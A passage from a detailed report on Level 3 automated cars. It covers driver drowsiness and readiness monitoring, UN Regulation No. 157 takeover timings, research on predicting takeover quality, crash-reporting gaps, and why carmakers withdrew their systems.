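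The method has limits even in manual driving. *Comparison of Lightweight Methods for Vehicle Dynamics-Based Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2025) used the same open data to compare four ways of detecting drowsiness from a vehicle's movements. In several cases the results differed significantly from those originally published. The best of the four classified 88 per cent of samples correctly. Its AUC was 0.85, which means it would give a randomly chosen drowsy sample a higher drowsiness score than a randomly chosen alert one 85 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

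An automated car therefore monitors the driver mainly with cameras, which usually have infrared lamps so that they work in the dark. Software finds the eyelids in each image and measures the distance between them to detect blinks and longer closures. Long, slow blinks suggest drowsiness. The software also uses the position of the pupils and the angle of the head to estimate where the driver is looking. A camera with a wider view can also locate the shoulders, elbows and hands to detect whether the driver is leaning over or holding a phone.

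These systems have difficulty tracking drowsiness while the driver is reading. The camera needs to see the eyes to track drowsiness continuously, and Huysamen and colleagues point out that it may lose them when the driver looks down at a book. Lowered eyelids can also look like closed ones. A carmaker can add cameras, or allow only activities that keep the driver's face in view, such as watching a film on the central display.

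Suppliers and fleet operators told Deans and colleagues that camera systems had improved greatly in the previous two or three years. The systems coped better with sunglasses, beards, masks and difficult light, but making them work for every driver remained a challenge. The European Union's rules on drowsiness and distraction warnings, and the tests by the car-safety programme Euro NCAP, are for people driving conventional cars. Deans and colleagues found no industry standard for testing driver monitoring or validating it in real use. A good Euro NCAP result therefore does not show that the camera can distinguish a driver absorbed in a book from one who has fallen asleep while reading.

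Researchers also disagree about what a drowsiness detector should detect. *Towards Generalizable Drowsiness Monitoring with Physiological Sensors* (2025) brings together four sets of recordings with four kinds of participant:

| Participants | What they did | How researchers established fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| 63 drivers, in one experiment after less than six hours' sleep | One hour of Level 3 driving | Drivers rated their own sleepiness |
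| 42 drivers | Two and a half hours of Level 3 driving with mental tasks | Drivers rated themselves every five minutes |
| 27 drivers | Up to an hour and a half of monotonous Level 2 driving | Independent raters judged video of their faces |
| 12 people, not driving | Physical exercise | Recordings from before and after the exercise |

A detector that matches the first two sets of labels predicts how sleepy people say they are, while one that matches the third predicts how sleepy they look. If passive fatigue distorts drivers' judgement of their own state, as Huysamen and colleagues fear, self-ratings are an unreliable standard for the condition a Level 3 car most needs to detect. Tiredness after exercise is a different condition from passive fatigue.

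### From fifteen minutes to thirty seconds

When UN delegates discussed driver availability in January 2016, they did not expect a car to recognise sleep. In session notes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposals concerning driver availability* (2016), the British delegate said "Sleeping cannot be solved yet", and the suppliers' association CLEPA said that eye recognition was not available for high-volume production cars. Sweden called for studies with sleeping drivers. The delegates were drafting rules for Level 2 steering systems, whose drivers remained fully responsible, so a driver who fell asleep undetected was breaking the rules as well as being in danger.

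Under one compromise proposal, the car would have checked that somebody was in the seat or wearing the belt and that the driver had done something, such as adjusting the air conditioning, in the past 15 minutes. At 130 km/h, a car covers more than 32 kilometres in that time. CLEPA and the carmakers' association OICA called the proposal a good compromise, but the Netherlands thought 15 minutes was too long and Sweden wanted five.

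The 30 seconds in Regulation No. 157 are a large improvement on that. The European Commission had asked TRL to help draft detailed requirements and tests for availability monitoring. In 2021, Huysamen and colleagues concluded that drafting them was not yet feasible, because sensors could not continuously and reliably track drowsiness, mental attention or what the driver was doing, and there was no agreement on which states were acceptable. Some of the nine experts they consulted thought that a Level 3 driver should stay engaged in the driving task.

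### Asleep at 130 km/h

If the driver with the paperback falls asleep just after the car has registered a blink and a movement of her head, the delay is the same as the one calculated earlier for a driver who faints. The table gives the latest times at which the Regulation allows the car to warn her, request a takeover and escalate the request, followed by the earliest time at which it may then begin to stop. The figures are for a car travelling at 130 km/h until it begins to stop, with a clear road ahead.

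| Time since she fell asleep | What the car does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 30 s | It drives normally, since the last signs of availability still count | 1.1 km |
| 30 s | It classes her as unavailable and gives a distinctive warning | 1.1 km |
| 45 s | It issues a takeover request and keeps driving | 1.6 km |
| 49 s | It escalates the request, which now includes a vibration or another signal she can feel | 1.8 km |
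| 55 s | It switches on the hazard lights and begins the minimum risk manoeuvre | 2.0 km |
| About 64 s | It comes to a standstill, if it brakes steadily at 4 m/s² | 2.1 km |

A carmaker can shorten this delay considerably. If a camera recognised closed eyes after three seconds and the car then warned the driver for five, the minimum risk manoeuvre could begin 18 seconds after she fell asleep. Most of that delay would be the ten seconds after the takeover request.

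The system drives throughout the 55 seconds. It keeps its distance from other vehicles, brakes or swerves if a collision is imminent, and responds to emergency vehicles. On a clear road, a sleeping driver is therefore in little more danger than a reading one. But if the system reaches a limit while she is asleep, such as roadworks detected after 20 seconds, it has to request a takeover immediately, although it still classes her as available. The minimum risk manoeuvre could then begin 30 seconds after she fell asleep, and the car would have to avoid the cones in the meantime.

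The rules work less well for a driver who keeps drifting in and out of sleep. The warning lasts only until the car detects an appropriate action from the driver. If she opens her eyes and sits up after 40 seconds, she can become available again, and if she then falls asleep, a new period of up to 30 seconds begins. She could spend much of an hour like this without receiving a takeover request. A sensible carmaker would program the car to count the warnings and respond differently after the second or third, but the availability rule doesn't require it.

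### Awake but not ready

Huysamen and colleagues describe a suitable driver as "available, ready, willing and able". They would have the car monitor five things: whether she is in her seat, how awake she is, whether she is attentive, what else she is doing and whether she has suddenly fallen ill. Blinks and head movements help to establish that a driver is awake, but the car can infer almost nothing from them about whether she is ready to change lanes.

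In an experiment by Vogelpohl and others, cited by Huysamen and colleagues, drivers took longer to look in the mirrors after a takeover request if they had been reading or playing a game. Their first look came after 5.6 seconds on average with no other task, 7.0 seconds after reading and 7.8 seconds after playing a game. The drivers who had been playing a game took 10.4 seconds to look at the speedometer. Drivers in many experiments brake or steer within two to four seconds, so a typical driver may well have control of the car before she knows what is behind it. An availability monitor would have correctly classified all of these drivers as available, because they were awake and responded.

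A car can still use what its camera detects before the takeover request. Huysamen and colleagues recommend giving drivers at least ten seconds to take over, and at least 15 if they are allowed to hold a book or a phone. Detecting a book in a driver's hands is much easier than judging how well the driver understands the traffic. A car that can give only ten seconds' warning could therefore prompt the driver to put the book away when the camera detects it.

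### Predicting readiness

Rezaei and Azarmi (2025), in *Driver-Net*, tried to detect readiness itself. They filmed 30 drivers in the Leeds simulator with three cameras covering the head, hands and whole body. Two experts watched 540 clips, each 10 to 25 seconds long, and labelled the driver "ready" or "not ready" in the last frame, about two seconds after a takeover request. A neural network learned to reproduce those labels from the last 1.6 seconds of video.

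Rezaei and Azarmi then repeatedly trained the network on four-fifths of the recordings and tested it on the remaining fifth. The best version matched the experts' judgements 95.4 per cent of the time. The abstract gives an accuracy of up to 95.8 per cent, but in the results tables that value appears only as precision, a different measure.

In a separate test on 398 videos, the network was 95.1 per cent accurate. But the published totals imply that only about 41 of those videos showed a ready driver, so a program that always answered "not ready" would have scored 90 per cent. The repeated tests are more informative, because the same program would have scored only 60 per cent on the full set of recordings.

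The network did poorly when it had only one source of information. In the lopsided test, it agreed with the experts 43 per cent of the time using only head angle, 69 per cent using only hand position and 71 per cent using only body posture. Regulation No. 157 allows a car to confirm attentiveness from head movement alone. That check differs from the network's, but the result is a reason to doubt that the head alone reveals much.

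These figures don't show that a car could judge its owner's readiness, for two reasons. First, each driver contributed 18 clips on average, and Rezaei and Azarmi do not report testing the network only on drivers excluded from its training data. The network may therefore have learned how particular people look when they are ready, and its accuracy on new drivers, including anyone who buys the car, is unknown. Second, the experts judged readiness from video, and their labels were not compared with how people drove afterwards. The network could match the experts' labels 95 per cent of the time and still be much less accurate at predicting a bad takeover.

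Other researchers define readiness by what drivers do. *Steering through Time* (2026) measures it as takeover time, from the request until the driver first steers, brakes or accelerates. This is objective, but a startled driver who swerves after one second would count as very ready. *DeepTake* (2020) aimed to predict takeover quality as well as response time, using data from the vehicle and the driver's body. Rezaei and Azarmi doubt that systems that depend on wearable sensors are practical in ordinary cars, since owners would have to put the sensors on for every journey.

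Liang and colleagues came closer to what a carmaker needs, because their model predicted how people would drive. But the model was too imprecise for a car to rely on, and it used questionnaires that drivers filled in after the takeover. A car would need those answers beforehand.

Azimi and colleagues found that the hazard affected the takeover much more than the driver's earlier activity did. After their first input, drivers took about 15 seconds on average to deal with a pedestrian who had walked into the road, but under nine to deal with a crashed car. A conversation or the memory task changed these averages by less than a second. If that holds more widely, a camera pointed at the driver misses most of what determines how the takeover will go, and the car would do better to combine the camera's data with what its other sensors detect on the road.

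Their result is limited as evidence about approved Level 3 cars. Regulation No. 157 restricts these cars to roads where pedestrians are prohibited, and both tasks left the participants' eyes and hands free, unlike reading a book. The analysis of brain activity also lists the pedestrian as the first event and the crash as the second, so practice may explain part of the difference. The comparison is between averages, so it does not show how a particular driver will take over.

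### Whether a car should refuse to hand over

Huysamen and colleagues argue that a car should not give control to someone who is too drowsy to drive safely. They would set the limit at level 7 on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, on which people rate themselves from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (fighting sleep). The EU's rules for drowsiness warnings use level 8.

They propose two ways of applying the limit at Level 3. The car could return control before the driver reaches the limit, but it would be handing over to someone who is already getting sleepy and relying on her to heed a drowsiness warning and take a break. Or it could keep driving until she is alert again, stopping by itself if it reaches the end of its operating conditions first. The second option is safer if the car correctly detects whether she is alert and has somewhere reasonable to stop.

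Even an accurate detector would make many mistakes, because most drivers are fit to take over. Take the hypothetical fleet that issues 20 million takeover requests a year, and suppose that 2 per cent of the drivers are truly unready. A detector that is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds of driver would produce these results:

| | Car hands over | Car refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 19.6 million ready drivers | 18.62 million | 980,000 |
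| 400,000 unready drivers | 20,000 | 380,000 |

Of the 1.36 million refusals, 72 per cent would be mistakes. Each mistake could leave an alert driver in a car that is stopping on a motorway, perhaps in a live lane. Wrong refusals would outnumber right ones unless the detector misjudged no more than about 2 per cent of ready drivers. The 95 per cent figure is also generous, since it is similar to the result for Driver-Net, whose network only had to match the judgements of two experts in a simulator.

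If the driver looks unready two seconds after the request, the car can refuse to hand over control, keep driving and check again two seconds later, when she may have checked the mirrors. Refusing is easiest where it matters least, such as before a motorway exit, where the delay does almost no harm. Close to the cones, the delay uses up time she needs, and if the system has failed, it may not be able to keep driving at all.

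Regulation No. 157 currently lets the driver override the system at any time, with narrow exceptions such as an imminent collision. The car is not generally allowed to keep control just because the driver seems tired.

On the evidence so far, no measure predicts takeover quality well enough to justify withholding control from a driver who is awake and reaching for the wheel. The case for withholding it is much clearer when a driver's eyes have been shut for several seconds, but that driver isn't asking for control. The car needs to warn her quickly and find a good place to stop.

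Weaker predictions are still useful where a mistake does little harm. If the detector indicates that the driver may be drowsy, the car can sound a chime, suggest a break or request the takeover earlier before an exit. If the detector is wrong, a driver who was reading loses a few seconds, though she will learn to ignore the warnings if this happens too often. To justify refusing to give a driver control, a carmaker would have to test the detector on drivers it was not trained on, record how they drove after taking over, and show that the drivers it marked as unready did worse than the car would have done by stopping.

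## What cars on public roads have shown

Cars in daily use could provide evidence that a laboratory cannot, because their owners take over with no experimenter present and perhaps weeks after the last unplanned takeover request. Three carmakers have offered Level 3 cars to customers: Honda in Japan, Mercedes-Benz in Germany and two American states, and BMW in Germany. They offered few cars, with automation mostly meant for slow traffic, and none appears to have published how often its customers failed to take over.

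### Three systems for slow traffic

| | Honda Traffic Jam Pilot | Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | BMW Personal Pilot L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered from | March 2021 | May 2022 in Germany, December 2023 in the US | 2024 |
| Top speed | About 50 km/h | Germany: 60 km/h, then 95 km/h from 2025; US: 40 mph (64 km/h) | 60 km/h |
| Main conditions | Congested expressways | Approved motorways; in the US, only in daylight | Motorways, with no roadworks, rain or near-freezing weather |
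| Published numbers | 100 cars planned | 114 cars in a US software update | None found |

Honda (2021) planned to build 100 Legend saloons with a conditionally automated driving system, priced at 11 million yen and available only on lease. Trend Micro gives the system's speed limit as 50 km/h. While the car drives through a traffic jam, the driver may watch television on the car's screen. If the driver ignores a takeover request, the alarm gets louder and the seat belt vibrates. The car then slows down with its hazard lights and horn on and moves to the hard shoulder if possible, though it may stop in its lane.

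Honda's handover gives drivers more help than the one UN Regulation No. 157 prescribes. According to Honda's technical page *Traffic Jam Pilot*, the car requests a takeover when the congestion clears, then switches to adaptive cruise control and lane-keeping assistance once the driver starts to drive. The Regulation forbids this kind of automatic switch to Level 2. Even a perfect record for Honda's drivers would therefore be weak evidence about how people perform when they have to steer unaided from the first second.

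Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved Drive Pilot in December 2021, and Mercedes began selling it in May 2022, according to The Robot Report. Mercedes-Benz's *Approved* (2024) announced that the authority had also cleared a version for speeds up to 95 km/h. In flowing traffic, this version works only in the right-hand lane and behind another vehicle, according to the company statement in Automotive World's *Mercedes-Benz increases top speed of its Level 3 automated driving system*.

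In the United States, Nevada certified the system in January 2023 (Mercedes-Benz, 2023), and California's Department of Motor Vehicles issued a permit in June that did not allow its use in roadworks, heavy rain or heavy fog (California DMV, 2023). Owners also had to watch a video on how to switch the system on and off before Mercedes would activate it, but the video gave them no practice in responding to a takeover request.

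American sales of cars with Drive Pilot were tiny at first. State records that Fortune obtained for *Mercedes becomes the first automaker to sell autonomous cars in the U.S* (2024) show that 65 were on offer in California in April 2024 and that dealers had sold one of them. Mercedes would not confirm its sales. The figure of 114 comes from Mercedes-Benz USA's *DRIVE PILOT Software Update* (2025), a notice to dealers. The figure covers only the cars that needed the update, which may not be every American car with Drive Pilot.

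BMW offered its system on the 7 Series. The system cost €5,110 in Germany and did not work at toll plazas or below 3°C, according to BMWBLOG's *BMW Explains Why It's Dropping Level 3 Self-Driving Tech* (2026).

The system is not allowed to drive through roadworks or in rain, so the car has to hand over to the driver when it reaches either. But at 60 km/h the car can stop within 35 metres, and the most common reason for a handover in a jam is probably that traffic has started to move. A driver who responds slowly then holds up the traffic behind. These are about the easiest handovers in conditional automation, and even the 95 km/h version had another vehicle to follow.

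### The crash reports

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires American carmakers and operators to report certain crashes if a system at Level 3 or above was in use at any time in the previous 30 seconds. The 30-second window is useful for studying handovers because it includes crashes that happen after the driver has taken over. It is slightly short, though, if steering can take 35 to 40 seconds to settle, as it did in the Leeds simulator.

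*Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* (Espeland, 2026) counts 1,493 such crashes between July 2021 and June 2025. Only four are labeled "L3 Prototype", which suggests test vehicles. Espeland's slides describe the method as covering Levels 4 and 5, so the count cannot establish that customers' Level 3 cars had no crashes.

Two Mercedes reports describe such crashes. Both come second-hand, reposted by Daniel in SD, a member of a Tesla owners' forum. In one, a test car in stop-and-go traffic braked for a truck that seemed to be moving into its lane, and a lorry hit it from behind. In the other, the driver switched Drive Pilot off to prepare for a motorway exit, looked for a gap in the next lane and braked. An SUV hit the car from behind about ten seconds after the handover. Neither crash injured anyone.

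A simulator study that measured only the distance to the car in front would have counted the second takeover as a success. But people driving manually also get hit from behind while looking for a gap, so one report cannot show that the automation contributed to the collision.

The American data have larger gaps for studying takeovers. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many cars they have or how far those cars travel, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Companies may also ask the agency to withhold the narrative, where a reader would look for a late response to a takeover request. The reports cover only crashes, so they leave out a driver who sleeps through a request while her car stops harmlessly.

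None of these records documents a customer who failed to respond to a takeover request, or a customer's car that stopped by itself. Such cases may still have happened, because the reporting rules would miss most of them.

### Who holds the recorder data

UN Regulation No. 157 requires a recorder, but national law governs who may read it, which in Germany means section 63a of the Road Traffic Act. A Bundestag paper reports that civil-rights and data-protection campaigners wanted the data kept in the vehicle, so that its keeper would physically control them. The members of parliament behind the paper also had to ask the government how many conditionally automated cars were registered in Germany.

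Storing the data in the car protects owners' privacy, but a researcher might have to ask each owner for access. NHTSA notes that automated driving systems tend to have relatively advanced recording and telemetry, so carmakers may already know what share of takeover requests went unanswered. They could publish that share without revealing anyone's name or route.

### Trials with a safety driver

Field trials fill part of the gap left by simulator studies because they test real cars in real traffic. The largest in Europe was L3Pilot, which ran from 2017 to 2021 on a budget of €68 million. Cao and colleagues report that more than 750 people tested 70 vehicles, and that 13 of the 34 partners were carmakers.

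Trials of prototypes still differ from ownership. A trained safety driver usually sits at the wheel or within reach of the controls. Takeovers by these professionals show only how professionals perform. When a volunteer takes over instead, the safety driver will step in before a slow response becomes a crash, so researchers have to guess what would have happened. Volunteers also know they are being watched, so they are unlikely to arrive exhausted or fall asleep during the drive.

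Selection bias adds to the problem. People who volunteer for such a trial probably like the technology, and companies often recruit their own staff, as BMW and Volvo did for the experiments described earlier. The headline figures are also totals of people and vehicles, but estimating how often drivers fail requires the number of takeover requests and the outcome of each.

### What a clean record can prove

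Suppose that a carmaker did publish its records and they contained no failures. How much that would prove depends on the number of handovers. If each one fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing *n* in a row without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

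(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The table applies this rule to some of the numbers above. It assumes that every handover succeeded, which nobody has shown.

| Handovers without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 100, or one for each Honda | 3% |
| 750, or one for each L3Pilot user | 0.4% |
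| 1,143, the number Liang and colleagues cite from four manufacturers' cars | 0.26% |
| 28,500, or one each working day for a year in 114 cars | 1 in 9,500 |
| 120,000 | 1 in 40,000 |

The last row is the break-even point from the earlier comparison with manual driving, which used invented figures. To rule out a higher rate, the carmaker would need 120,000 handovers without a crash. A single crash would raise the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, and the carmaker would need about 190,000 handovers.

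The 114 Mercedes cars would reach 120,000 handovers in a little over four years if each made one every working day, but most would be routine handovers at the end of a traffic jam. If each car issued five unplanned requests a year, the fleet would produce 570 a year and need about 210 years to reach 120,000. The carmaker cannot make up the shortfall with routine handovers because they carry a different risk, and it would learn very little about a handover at 130 km/h from 120,000 at 60 km/h.

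The rule also treats handovers as independent, but the same few owners perform all of them. And S-Class buyers are not representative of drivers in general.

Distance figures have the same limit. Honda drove its test cars about 1.3 million kilometres on expressways before the launch. Even if they never crashed, the true rate could still have been one crash every 430,000 kilometres, more than twice the hypothetical rate for manual driving. Honda also simulated some ten million traffic situations. Simulations can expose software faults, but they cannot show whether a customer watching television will respond to a takeover request.

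### Why the carmakers withdrew

Carmakers began to withdraw their systems before customers could add much to the record. Stellantis, whose brands include Peugeot and Fiat, never sold its system, AutoDrive. It announced in February 2025 that AutoDrive was ready for use, then shelved it because of cost, technical challenges and uncertain demand, according to 凤凰网's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026), a Chinese news report on three carmakers' withdrawals.

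BMW left its Level 3 system out of the revised 7 Series in spring 2026. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said demand was "not at a stage where we could be profitable". The Level 2 system that replaced it works at motorway speeds and costs €1,450 on the iX3, less than a third of the Level 3 system's price. According to auto motor und sport's *BMW streicht Level 3 im 7er zur Modellpflege* ("BMW drops Level 3 from the 7 Series for its facelift"), the manufacturer's responsibility while the Level 3 system is driving also made validation and documentation more demanding.

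Mercedes left Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class and EQS, citing lukewarm demand and high production costs, according to Auto.cz's *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* ("Drive Pilot was ahead of its time, Mercedes-Benz admits"). WardsAuto adds the difficulty of certifying the system state by state in America. Jacobs, in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*, reports that Mercedes also ended its contract with Luminar, which supplied the car's laser sensor, because Luminar had not met the terms.

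Nobody on this list says that drivers took over badly, but that is weak evidence that they took over well, because carmakers would rather blame the market than their own product. Mercedes's actions are more informative. More than two years after the first sales, it raised the top speed to 95 km/h and gave existing owners the faster version free. It probably would not have done that if its customers had been ignoring takeover requests.

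The best evidence for a safety motive is from July 2021, when Fortune (2021) reported that BMW had postponed Level 3 in its electric iX, "citing safety concerns". The concerns may have been about the handover, the sensors or the software. Three years later, BMW was confident enough to sell a Level 3 system.

Handovers probably contributed indirectly, through cost and inconvenience. The car has to keep driving until somebody takes over, even if a part fails, and this requires duplicate equipment. WardsAuto reports that to reach Level 3, Mercedes would mainly have to add fully redundant steering, braking and power to its newest Level 2 cars. S&P Global lists regular deactivation among the reasons the systems disappointed customers. Every deactivation is a handover, and frequent handovers leave the driver little uninterrupted time to read.

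Carmakers may also have kept the operating conditions narrow out of caution about the driver. Mercedes wrote in its 2024 announcement that it was working towards higher speeds and "longer handover times", which suggests it considered the two connected. But sensor range, approval rules and the difficulty of driving in rain would have limited the conditions too, and no carmaker has published how much each factor mattered.

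The move to Level 2 also doesn't show what the carmakers think of drivers. A company that had lost faith in people as a fallback seems unlikely to choose a system that needs them to catch its errors without any request. But Level 2 leaves the driver responsible, so a company that feared paying for bad handovers might prefer it. The handover problem may have caused the retreat, but the public evidence for cost, demand and narrow use as causes is much stronger.

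### Will Mercedes come back to Level 3?

Reports from November 2026 disagree about whether Mercedes is abandoning Level 3. *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*, an article on the car site Motor1, says the company plans to skip Level 3 and put Level 4 in production cars some time after 2030. Auto.cz, drawing on the same press meeting with chief technology officer Jörg Burzer, concludes that Mercedes has changed its priorities without abandoning Level 3.

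| Date (2026) | Speaker | Reported position on Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| January | Tobias Mueller, spokesman | Another system will come in two or three years |
| June | Georges Massing, head of assistance systems | Mercedes is not giving it up |
| October | Burzer, with a vice-president of Nvidia | A version for 130 km/h could come in the next few years |
| November | Burzer, according to Motor1 | Mercedes will skip it and concentrate on Level 4 |
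| November | Burzer, according to Auto.cz | Level 4 is the next big step; a new Level 3 version remains possible |

The evidence favours Auto.cz's account. Motor1's direct quotations are about having been "too early", and the plan to skip Level 3 appears only in the article's paraphrase. Burzer also told InsideEVs' *Mercedes' Answer To Tesla FSD Requires Hands On The Wheel* that "the big question is when is level 3 coming", which suggests he had not just cancelled it. Still, Mercedes has not announced a date, and its plans could easily change in two or three years.

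Similarly, BMW is continuing development despite the weak demand, according to Padeanu (2026) in *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*.

### China moves the other way

While German carmakers were pulling back, China began approving Level 3 cars. In December 2025 its industry ministry granted the first two conditional permits, one for a Changan model in traffic jams at up to 50 km/h in Chongqing and the other for an Arcfox at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Both were for trials by fleet operators on designated roads, so private owners did not at first get the cars.

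The mandatory national standard due to take effect in July 2027 was still being prepared in June 2026. That month, Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reported that the ministry planned to add more detailed requirements for Levels 3 and 4 to the global rules and to strengthen user training so that people would not misuse the systems. If that training includes practising a takeover, it will go further than California's video and come closer to the training Bainbridge wanted for plant operators.

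S&P Global reports that mainland China prohibits hands-free driving at Level 3 as well as Level 2. A driver who has to keep a hand on the wheel should take over faster than one holding a book, but also has less reason to buy the system. Takeover times measured under such a rule would not apply to a driver in Germany who is using both hands for something else.

### Back to watching the road

Carmakers elsewhere are focusing on Level 2 systems that work in far more places. BMW's system already allows hands-off driving on motorways at up to 130 km/h and changes lanes when the driver confirms with a glance. It will extend to city streets in 2027, according to Padeanu (2026) in *BMW Is Bringing Partially Automated Driving To Cities*. Mercedes plans to offer its own version to selected Californian owners in December 2026 and to the rest of the United States the following spring, according to Bierenkoven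 in *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, who also reports that the company came to "regret" rushing Level 3.

These cars monitor whether the driver is watching the road. A BMW will not pull away from a traffic light if its camera detects that the driver is looking elsewhere, and Mercedes requires a hand on the wheel off the motorway. The driver therefore has less to catch up on when something goes wrong, but must again do the monitoring that Bainbridge thought people could not keep up for long.

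S&P Global expects Level 2 systems of this kind to spread much faster than Level 3 until 2030. They will produce many records of drivers correcting their cars, but those drivers will have been watching the road, usually with no takeover request to prompt them. Because Level 3 fleets are small, there is little data on how drivers who were legally reading respond to a takeover request, and the Level 2 records cannot fill that gap.
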